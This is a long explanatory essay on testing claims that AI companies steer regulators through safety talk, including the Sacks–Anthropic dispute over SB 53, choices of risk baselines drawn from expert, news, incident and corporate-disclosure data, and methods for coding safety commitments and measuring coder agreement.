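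Article 5.3 assumes that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with those of public health. Few people would say that of AI, which may help doctors as well as fraudsters. Gilmore and colleagues think this difference matters little, because in their view the conflict arises from companies existing to make profits and governments to serve the public, and the product determines only how much harm follows. By that argument, AI companies should have no part in making the policies that govern them. Governments would find this difficult, since much of what they need to know about the most powerful models is known only inside the companies. Gilmore and colleagues do allow officials to consult an industry about carrying out a policy, if the contact is strictly necessary and conducted openly.

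Nobody has an archive of AI companies' internal files comparable to the millions of pages from tobacco companies. Lawsuits and leaks have revealed some documents, but an investigator must rely mainly on what the companies publish, what they tell legislators and what they do. Those sources can show quite well which risks the companies emphasize and who benefits, but they provide much less evidence of intent.

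## Stating the suspicion so that evidence could refute it

"They are distracting us" is a common complaint about AI companies' talk of safety, and as it stands nobody could prove it wrong. It leaves open which company is doing the distracting, whom it distracts and from what, so a critic who loses the argument about one company or one law can simply move on to another. A claim that evidence could refute has to fill in seven blanks:

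> Company C, through channel M, raised risk A relative to risk B before regulator R in period T, and gained G.

The channel is the means of influence, such as a published pledge, testimony or a private meeting, and naming it lets an investigator know which records to read. Naming the regulator matters because a company may take different positions with a state legislature and a federal agency. The claim has to name both the risk that gained attention and the one that lost it, because showing that a company talks a lot about bioweapons doesn't show what officials neglected as a result. Stating the period rules out causes that came too late. The gain has to be something an outsider could check, like a cost that falls on a competitor or a duty that legislators dropped from a bill, rather than something as vague as "influence" or "legitimacy".

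### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

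The charge draws on a theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by welcoming strict rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) extends the worry to new technology, arguing that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from a perceived threat may end up serving the dominant companies.

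Sacks did not say which risk Anthropic was pushing down the agenda, but he came close in August 2026, when he repeated the charge. He wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers advanced AI too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize", as Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports. That makes the neglected risk the concentration of AI in a few companies. A testable version of his charge might then read:

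> Between January and September 2025, Anthropic's public statements and contacts with legislators led California's legislature to put catastrophic risks ahead of the concentration of AI in a few companies. Anthropic gained a law that burdens startups more than it burdens Anthropic.

The law is SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. Clark's essay appeared in October, so it cannot have influenced the legislature's vote on the bill, even if it illustrates how the company talks.

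According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. This does not answer the charge. Amodei (2025) responded more specifically in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, writing that SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them work with Anthropic.

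The law does contain the exemption, but it is narrower than Amodei's account suggests. A smaller developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But very few startups train models that large. Unless Sacks can show that SB 53 costs startups a significant amount in some other way, the alleged gain does not exist and the claim fails.

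The word "principally" can also be tested. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill on catastrophic risk, SB 1047, in California's legislature in February 2024. Anthropic asked for a less prescriptive bill, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If legislators would have returned to the subject in 2025 without Anthropic's encouragement, the company can hardly be the main cause. Sacks could reply that he meant the many bills in other states, but he would then need to name them and show what Anthropic did about each.

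Anthropic would more plausibly gain an advantage over other large developers than over startups. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy, including a former congressional staffer who suggested that large companies may want a law that codifies what they already do, because it spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them. Anthropic had published a safety framework since 2023, so a duty to publish one would cost it little, but could cost more for another large developer that had none. This claim has a different victim from the claim about startups, so it should be stated separately. Substituting one for the other without saying so when the startup claim fails would make the charge impossible to refute.

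In the exchange of August 2026, Amodei said the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He also said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An investigator can check these claims bill by bill. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can easily meet a duty to shut it down after an incident, but this is nearly impossible for a company that has released copies publicly.

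Kahn writes that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. A rule can burden small companies more than large ones without driving them out of the market, so a critic who claims that large companies gain from a rule should say which of these two effects they mean.

Sacks has his own interest, since venture capitalists invest in startups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to benefit. Sacks's interest is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the charge false.

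### Three rival accusations

*Talk of catastrophe hides present harms.* In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded that June with an editorial arguing that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. Researchers have since run experiments on whether such talk distracts people, but the charge is about regulators, and evidence could refute it only if it names a regulator and a harm.

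The companies' best answer is in the documents they publish about their own models. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched such documents from seven American and Chinese developers, covering 2022 to 2025, for words connected with various risks. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the beginning. Cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years, which fits the accusation, but the topics that developers distinctly underplayed were addiction to chatbots and deskilling, the loss of abilities people stop practicing because AI does the work. "Present harms" is too broad for risk B, because this evidence gives some support to the suspicion about addiction but counts against it for discrimination.

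Even then, the gap may have other causes. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies work on what the law already covers and on what they can easily detect in a piece of text, and that dependence is harder to detect because it develops over many conversations. They also found that academic researchers neglect the same subjects. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They partly blame industry's influence on academic research, but say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

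*Talk of innovation and China hides catastrophic risks and developers' duties.* Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made a version of this charge. One said companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States can't win an "AI arms race" with China if it regulates general-purpose AI. Another pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". This expert said many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

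People who make the China argument would say that they are hiding nothing, because they consider falling behind China the greater danger. Sacks argued in August 2026 that a federal AI regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the country against a rival that would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn objects that some Chinese rules, such as those on identifying AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. People who raise the threat from China also don't always oppose regulation. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei defended SB 53 and argued that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of advanced chips to China. An investigator should therefore record what a company wants done about China, because counting how often it mentions the country would put Amodei and Sacks on the same side.

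*Voluntary testing displaces legal duties.* *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a loop in how companies talk about evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which supports leaving safety to their own frameworks. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which supports doing more research before passing any strict law. That research then makes the tests look more rigorous. OpenAI called evaluation practices nascent in a 2023 response to a request for comment. Amodei wrote in his 2024 letter on SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

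That sentence also contains the company's defense: legislators who write today's tests into law may be stuck with bad ones. A company can honestly hold both positions, since it can replace a poor test within weeks and a legislature cannot. The accusation would be stronger if a company used a particular test to justify releasing a model and, in the same months, told legislators that the test was too unreliable to require. It would be weaker if the company later supported making its voluntary practice a legal duty, as Anthropic did with SB 53.

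#### Which accusations conflict

| Accusation | Risk pushed up | Risk pushed down | Alleged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe hides present harms | Catastrophic risks | Present harms, such as addiction | No new duties for products already on sale |
| Safety talk burdens rivals | Catastrophic risks | Concentration of AI in a few companies | Binding rules that smaller rivals and open models struggle to meet |
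| Innovation and China hide catastrophic risks | Falling behind China, slower growth | Catastrophic risks | Few or no binding rules |
| Voluntary testing displaces legal duties | Dangers that companies can test for | Harms that only binding duties would address | Rules that stay voluntary |

The accusation about China is incompatible with each of the two above it, because a company cannot move catastrophic risks both up and down the same regulator's agenda in the same period. Sacks's accusation conflicts with the one about voluntary testing, because a company cannot gain both from a strict law that cripples its rivals and from the absence of that law. The other combinations are possible. For instance, a company could draw attention from addiction to catastrophe and then offer its own tests as the remedy.

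Conflicting accusations may each be true of different companies, or of one company at different times or in different settings. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A critic who believes this should write two sentences, one about companies' public positions and one about their private positions, and look for evidence of both.

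Anthropic asked for a looser bill in 2024, which fits the accusation about voluntary testing, and supported a bill in 2025, which fits Sacks's accusation. Critics who accept both accusations without tying them to particular dates or bills will find the company guilty whether it supports or opposes a law, so no conduct could count in its favor.

### Where to look for the channel

Wei and colleagues list 15 ways an industry can influence policy, from donations to hiring former officials. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people in government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, most of them in the United States. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee the list and asked which items mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in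 ten, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine.

Agenda-setting in this study is broader than steering, because it includes promoting a default standard or a way of measuring harm as well as emphasizing some risks over others. The examples are more useful than the count. One interviewee described workshops where companies give policymakers their own account of which harms are salient. Another said that developers keep attention on the text and images their models produce, so that police, military and surveillance uses go unexamined. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Interviewees also worried that voluntary commitments and safety frameworks "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, although Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

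The figure of 15 out of 17 shows broad agreement among informed outsiders who had been shown the term. It cannot show that the tactic worked, and most of the interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three said that AI companies had no such goal because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

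*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer catalog of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers used the list to label 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

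Two members of the team read each article separately and recorded which mechanisms it showed. They chose exactly the same ones for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and kept only the labels both could accept. For example, one reader labeled a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and a German defense startup as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and dropped the label. Because the final list depends on these discussions, another team using the same definitions might well arrive at a different total.

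The total also depends on which articles the team read. The team drew 25 at random from a collection of articles about capture that its own experts had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, chosen partly by words in their headlines, such as "regulat", "Musk" and "OpenAI". Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. This large gap suggests that the numbers reflect the choice of articles more than how often companies lobby.

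Some of the labels also cover conduct that is far from regulatory capture. A company that breaks copyright law counts as an instance, whether or not it influences any regulator. Officials who repeat an industry's position and ignore others count too, even if they reached that view on their own. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture, and that their results cannot show what caused any regulatory outcome. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than the labeling supports. The 27 mechanisms are more useful as a checklist for filling in the channel. In the California example, an investigator could use them to look for private meetings, sponsored research or a public campaign on SB 53.

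Neither catalog covers in much depth the possibility that a technical measure could itself be the channel. Yew and Judge examine this by separating a technology's frame, meaning the purpose companies give for it, from its effect on regulation. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. The frame was privacy, because neither company saw the other's readable customer data. That frame can be accurate even though the encryption also supported an argument that the data was no longer personal and so fell outside privacy law.

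The separation is useful because an investigator can accept that a safety test works and that its builders mean well, and still ask whether it makes a binding rule less likely. Yew and Judge call these effects "ulterior", which hints at a motive, but their argument depends on evidence that the effects occurred, not on motive. The strength of that evidence varies across their examples. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law exempted much of it. That sequence is consistent with influence, but GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons also pressed for better treatment of open-source AI in 2023, so an investigator cannot tell from the exemption alone what Google's request achieved.

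## Choosing a baseline for which risks deserve attention

To judge whether a company's safety pledge steers regulators away from a risk, an investigator needs a baseline for how much attention that risk should get or used to get. For example, if a pledge has ten passages on weapons and two on discrimination, a critic may say it steers regulators away from discrimination, while the company may reply that two passages are enough because weapons could kill far more people. Once there is a baseline, the investigator can calculate an emphasis ratio by dividing a risk's share of the company's text by its share of the baseline.

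### Six candidates

Of the usual baselines, only expert judgment is meant to weigh harms that have not happened yet. Its weakness is that experts may have chosen to study a risk because it already worried them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) add that experts can miss harms that only users or affected communities experience, and that risk assessments rely heavily on experts from rich countries.

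Records of past incidents have the advantage of covering harms that really occurred. Two well-known collections are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both draw on news reports, so they are likely to miss harms that nobody notices. For example, a person whom a hiring program rejects unfairly may never find out why. Incident records also leave out harms that have not happened yet. The count for AI-aided pandemics will be zero until one happens, so any company that mentions the risk would seem to be exaggerating by this baseline.

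Public concern matters in a democracy whether or not experts share it. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 56 percent of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job losses, compared with 25 percent of AI experts. A company that says little about jobs would therefore look evasive if judged by public concern but reasonable if judged by expert concern. However, poll answers depend on which risks the pollster lists.

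News coverage is easier to measure over time and across countries. Allaham and colleagues collected 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, from outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered what the researchers call societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks, which included human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks in 1.9 percent. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8) and environmental risks less often (0.7 against 2.4), so the choice of outlets affects the baseline. The researchers used a language model to sort the articles and dropped six of their twelve categories because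 it sorted them poorly. One of the six was about power, so this baseline has no figure for the concentration of AI in a few companies.

The most literal baseline for "away from" is the regulator's own earlier priorities, which show where its attention was before the company spoke. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, explanation, and access to a human alternative. None was specifically about weapons or loss of control. Compared with that document, the voluntary commitments of July 2023 look like a turn toward catastrophic risks. But a regulator's earlier priorities may have been wrong or the result of lobbying. They can also go out of date, and OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two documents.

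Other commenters' submissions are the closest comparison for a company's own. When a government invites comments on a proposed rule, universities, unions and trade groups answer the same questions as the company at the same time, although they also choose whether to take part and may have interests of their own.

An investigator should pick a baseline that the company has had little influence over. News coverage may not meet this standard, because reporters write about what the heads of AI companies say. When several of them signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, they created some of the coverage that a critic might later measure them against.

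### The MIT list and the Delphi study

Comparing a pledge with any baseline requires a common list of risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain one in a database called the AI Risk Repository. It lists 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of these risks into 24 types in seven groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
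| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human creativity; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
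| AI system failures | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

"Misalignment" means an AI system acts against the goals or values of people, especially those who designed or use it. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states race to release AI and neglect safety. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under either of these last two labels.

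The best expert baseline that uses this list is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organizers then show them how the group answered and why, and each expert may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing the reasons helps resolve disputes that arise only because people read a question differently.

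For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round survey between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk, generally users and the public, and who was most responsible for addressing it, generally governments and the developers of general-purpose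 AI.

Experts rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information as the five most severe risks if nothing changes. Their average scores range only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and false information 12.8 percent. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance. A purely financial loss could count as catastrophic, so these estimates are not forecasts of mass death.

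The figures may well be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The ranking would still hold if the experts exaggerated every risk equally, but they may not have. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 people judged environmental harm and 163 judged lack of transparency. The ranking therefore partly compares different groups of people. Of the experts whose region is known, 79 percent were from Europe or North America.

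### How the choice can reverse the verdict

The experts also chose, from the full list, the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers underplay addiction to chatbots, which looks like a sensible choice of priorities if the baseline is severity but more like neglect if it is the experts' own list of concerns.

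Baselines from different sources can also lead to opposite conclusions. A company might publish three passages on loss of control over AI for every four on discrimination. In the news articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, existential risks appeared about half as often as discrimination (7.2 percent of articles against 13.0), so by that standard the company overemphasizes loss of control. The Delphi experts gave misalignment and discrimination almost the same chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm (39.3 and 39.4 percent). If attention should be proportional to that chance, the company says too little about loss of control.

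The ranking of risks also depends on the cutoff for harm. In the Delphi study, a harm was severe if it caused a loss of $100 million, which an ordinary fraud can do. False information ranks third and misalignment fourteenth when severe and catastrophic harm are counted together, but misalignment ranks higher when only catastrophic harm is counted, at about 17 percent to false information's 12.8. If companies and governments take practical precautions, environmental harm and unemployment move into the five risks most likely to be catastrophic, because the experts expected precautions to help less with those two than with a race between developers.

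A regulator can't tell from any of these rankings where its next hour of work would do the most good. A moderate risk that a simple rule could fix may deserve more attention than a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which risks were easiest to reduce.

An investigator who reads the pledges first can always find a baseline that supports the accusation against the company, or one that undermines it. Investigators should therefore choose the baseline before reading the pledges, explain why it suits the accusation, and calculate the result with at least one other. A critic who says that companies distract officials from current harms has good reason to start with past incidents, but should also use a baseline in which future harms can score above zero. If the baselines give different results, the evidence on emphasis is inconclusive, and the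 critic needs to argue openly for one baseline over the other.

### What large companies acknowledge

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, compared the Delphi ratings with what 200 of the world's largest listed companies said in public. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies. A language model flagged passages that recognized an AI risk, and a human reviewer decided whether each company had acknowledged each of the 24 risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk even if it didn't say what it was doing about it.

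Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none either. Among the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 35 weapons and cyberattacks, 29 fraud, 26 loss of privacy and 25 the devaluation of human creativity. Only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics.

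To see whether companies acknowledge the worst risks most often, the researchers used a rank correlation called Spearman's rho. It compares the order of two lists. A value of 1 means that the lists are in the same order, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that knowing one order doesn't help to predict the other. Five of the risks are enough to show how it works:

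| Risk | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm | Severity rank | Top 100 companies acknowledging it | Acknowledgment rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 1 | 4% | 4 | 9 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 2 | 35% | 2 | 0 |
| Loss of privacy | 44.0% | 3 | 26% | 3 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 4 | 41% | 1 | 9 |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | 5 | 2% | 5 | 0 |

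The squared differences add up to 18. With *n* items and no ties, the formula for rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 108/120, or 0.1, so the two orders are almost unrelated. But with so few items, replacing one can change the result. Fraud has a 35.8 percent chance of severe or catastrophic harm, and 29 percent of the companies acknowledged it. Replacing misalignment with fraud changes rho from 0.1 to −0.5.

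For 23 risks, rho was −0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The researchers excluded AI welfare because the question had confused the experts. With only 23 risks, the interval is wide, so companies might moderately avoid the worst risks or slightly favor them. But the result rules out a close match between the risks experts fear most and those companies acknowledge. The result was similar under the assumption of practical precautions, with a rho of −0.26 and an interval from −0.65 to 0.20.

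A company's line of business was a better predictor of which risks it acknowledged. For each additional point of vulnerability that the experts gave a sector on a five-point scale, the share of companies acknowledging the risk was 7.4 percentage points higher. This suggests that companies talk about what might hurt them, which they could do without intending to steer regulators. Companies that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it.

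#### The charge of talking up catastrophe

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and two acknowledged misalignment, although the experts considered discrimination and misalignment about equally likely to do severe harm. If these companies were using their public documents to focus attention on runaway AI, we would expect more of them to acknowledge misalignment than discrimination.

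Eight of the 13 did acknowledge weapons and cyberattacks, which fits the accusation somewhat better. But that category is broad enough to include both bioweapons and criminals using AI to write malware. Many companies with no interest in AI policy would warn about malware too.

The finding on power centralization fits a different complaint, made by David Sacks, that talk of danger obscures the concentration of AI in a few companies. None of the 200 companies acknowledged that risk, which the experts put among the five most severe. But companies have a reason not to describe themselves as too powerful in documents that competition authorities can read. Their silence also doesn't show that officials overlooked the risk.

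The study omits OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies critics most often accuse of talking up catastrophe, because neither was publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample. The researchers also excluded model cards, which describe individual models and are where developers often report tests for dangerous capabilities. The result therefore counts against the accusation for large listed developers, but is little evidence about the accusation as Sacks made it.

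Acknowledging a risk is also much weaker than advocating for action on it. One sentence in an annual report counts the same as a long policy document, and neither shows what a company asks of legislators. A company could mention discrimination once to satisfy its lawyers, then brief officials only on bioweapons. Some of the companies in the sample also help fund MIT FutureTech, the research group behind both studies, though Saeri and colleagues say no funder influenced the findings.

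### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. The report must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A company that leaves out or misstates something important can face fines or lawsuits, so it risks more by getting a 10-K wrong than by getting a pledge wrong.

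Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in filings for 2020 to 43 percent in filings for 2024. The researchers then read the AI passages from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology companies. Legal risks took up an average of 11 sentences per filing, competitive risks eight and harms to society five. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities, environmental harm or workers losing their jobs to AI.

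The large technology companies tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse and rarely to their own decisions. Meta, for instance, wrote that it may lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties". Tobacco companies shifted responsibility in a similar way when they blamed shopkeepers for sales to minors, but Meta's statement may also be accurate, because anyone can download some of its models.

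The silence about jobs and the environment in 10-K filings is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies use a 10-K to disclose risks to their own business, so a harm to the public belongs there only if it might lead to a lawsuit, a new law or lost sales. Companies also acknowledge different harms in different types of document. In *Unmitigated?*, which covered sustainability reports and AI policies as well as filings, seven of the 13 general-purpose developers acknowledged environmental harm and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Reading only the filings would have given the impression that large technology companies never mention either.

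For the same reason, 10-K filings make a poor baseline for what regulators should worry about. They are more useful for showing how a company might benefit from regulators' neglect of a risk, because in them companies tell investors which laws they expect to cost them money. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned of compliance burdens and penalties under the European Union's AI Act, and other companies warned of intellectual property disputes. If a company tells investors that it fears a copyright law and tells legislators that bioweapons are the urgent problem, both statements may be true, but the filing is evidence that the company would gain if the legislators never acted on copyright.

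## Coding what the commitment texts cover and leave out

Once investigators have chosen a baseline, they can read the pledges and label each passage by the risk it concerns and what the company promises to do about it. Social scientists call this coding, and they call the written rules for labeling a codebook. A company that disputes the result can apply the same rules to the text and point to the passages it would label differently.

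### Assembling and dividing the texts

The first step is to collect every version, because small changes of wording can alter what a pledge covers. The White House published its voluntary commitments twice in 2023, in July for the first seven companies and in September for eight more. The July promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then available. The September text covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it can cover new models from a company behind the leaders that the July text would have left out. Safety frameworks change more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and early April 2026, and the company issued a seventh later that month.

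Some commitment texts are not public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish a voluntary framework for federal reviews of advanced models. The framework supports an executive order he signed in June. An investigator should list such a text as missing and draw no conclusion about which risks it covers.

The next step is to divide each text into passages, usually sentences or bullet points that each contain one promise or describe one danger. If a sentence names two risks, the simplest rule is to split it, so that every passage has one risk and the shares add up to 100 percent. Summaries that repeat the main text should be left out, because a long summary would make the company seem to care more about whatever is in it.

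### The codebook

For each passage, the coder fills in six fields.

| Field | What the coder records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The specific risk, or a broad term if the passage has nothing more specific | Discrimination; "severe risks" |
| Source of danger | The developer, a user, a foreign state, the AI itself, or nobody | A model that copies itself: the AI |
| Strength of verb | How firmly the company binds itself, from 0 to 3 | "Aim to": 1 |
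| Trigger | The event that obliges the company to act | A model passes a test for weapons knowledge |
| Verifier | Who checks: company staff, an outside auditor, a government, or nobody | An outside auditor |
| Exceptions | What releases the company from the promise | A rival releases a dangerous model first |

It can be hard for coders to decide which risk a passage covers. Companies often promise to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves. They also promise to test whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. Both passages are about cybersecurity, but only the second is about a danger from what the AI can do, so the codebook needs a rule to distinguish them.

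The "source of danger" field records whom or what the company blames. Tobacco companies and online platforms often shifted responsibility to shopkeepers, parents or people who abused the service. The field will show whether an AI company repeatedly mentions criminals and runaway models in its pledge but never its own decision to release a product early.

A workable scale scores each commitment by its verb. A risk that the company only mentions scores 0, and an aim or a promise of research scores 1. A definite step, such as running a test or publishing a report, scores 2, and a promise to keep a risk below a limit or else stop scores 3. The White House accord's signatories promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, which scores 2, though they set no date for the auditors to finish. Stan reports that the signatories would only "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance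 by the end of January, which scores 1.

The scale also picks up changes that a list of risks would miss. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which scores 3. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company put its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. Because these recommendations aren't binding, they score 0 as promises, however strict the recommended measures are. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considered it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

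Within one document, different risks can trigger different safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that company's safety framework, points out that a "High" rating for biological and chemical capabilities triggers security controls and safeguards against misuse, but that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

Exceptions are easy to overlook because they often appear far from the promise they qualify. For example, AiNews reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A coder who recorded only the requirements would overstate OpenAI's commitment.

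### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code the same sample separately before either codes the rest. Suppose they read 100 passages and decide whether each names a specific risk. They both say yes to 65 and both say no to 20, so they agree on 85, but they would have agreed on many passages by luck.

The first coder said yes to 70 passages and the second to 75. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would both have said yes 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5 percent of the time and both said no 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

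> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's much-cited 1977 scale calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a related measure, wanted at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. By his standard, these coders should discuss their 15 disagreements, clarify the rules and try again on new passages, because a retest on the old ones would mostly measure how well they remember the discussion.

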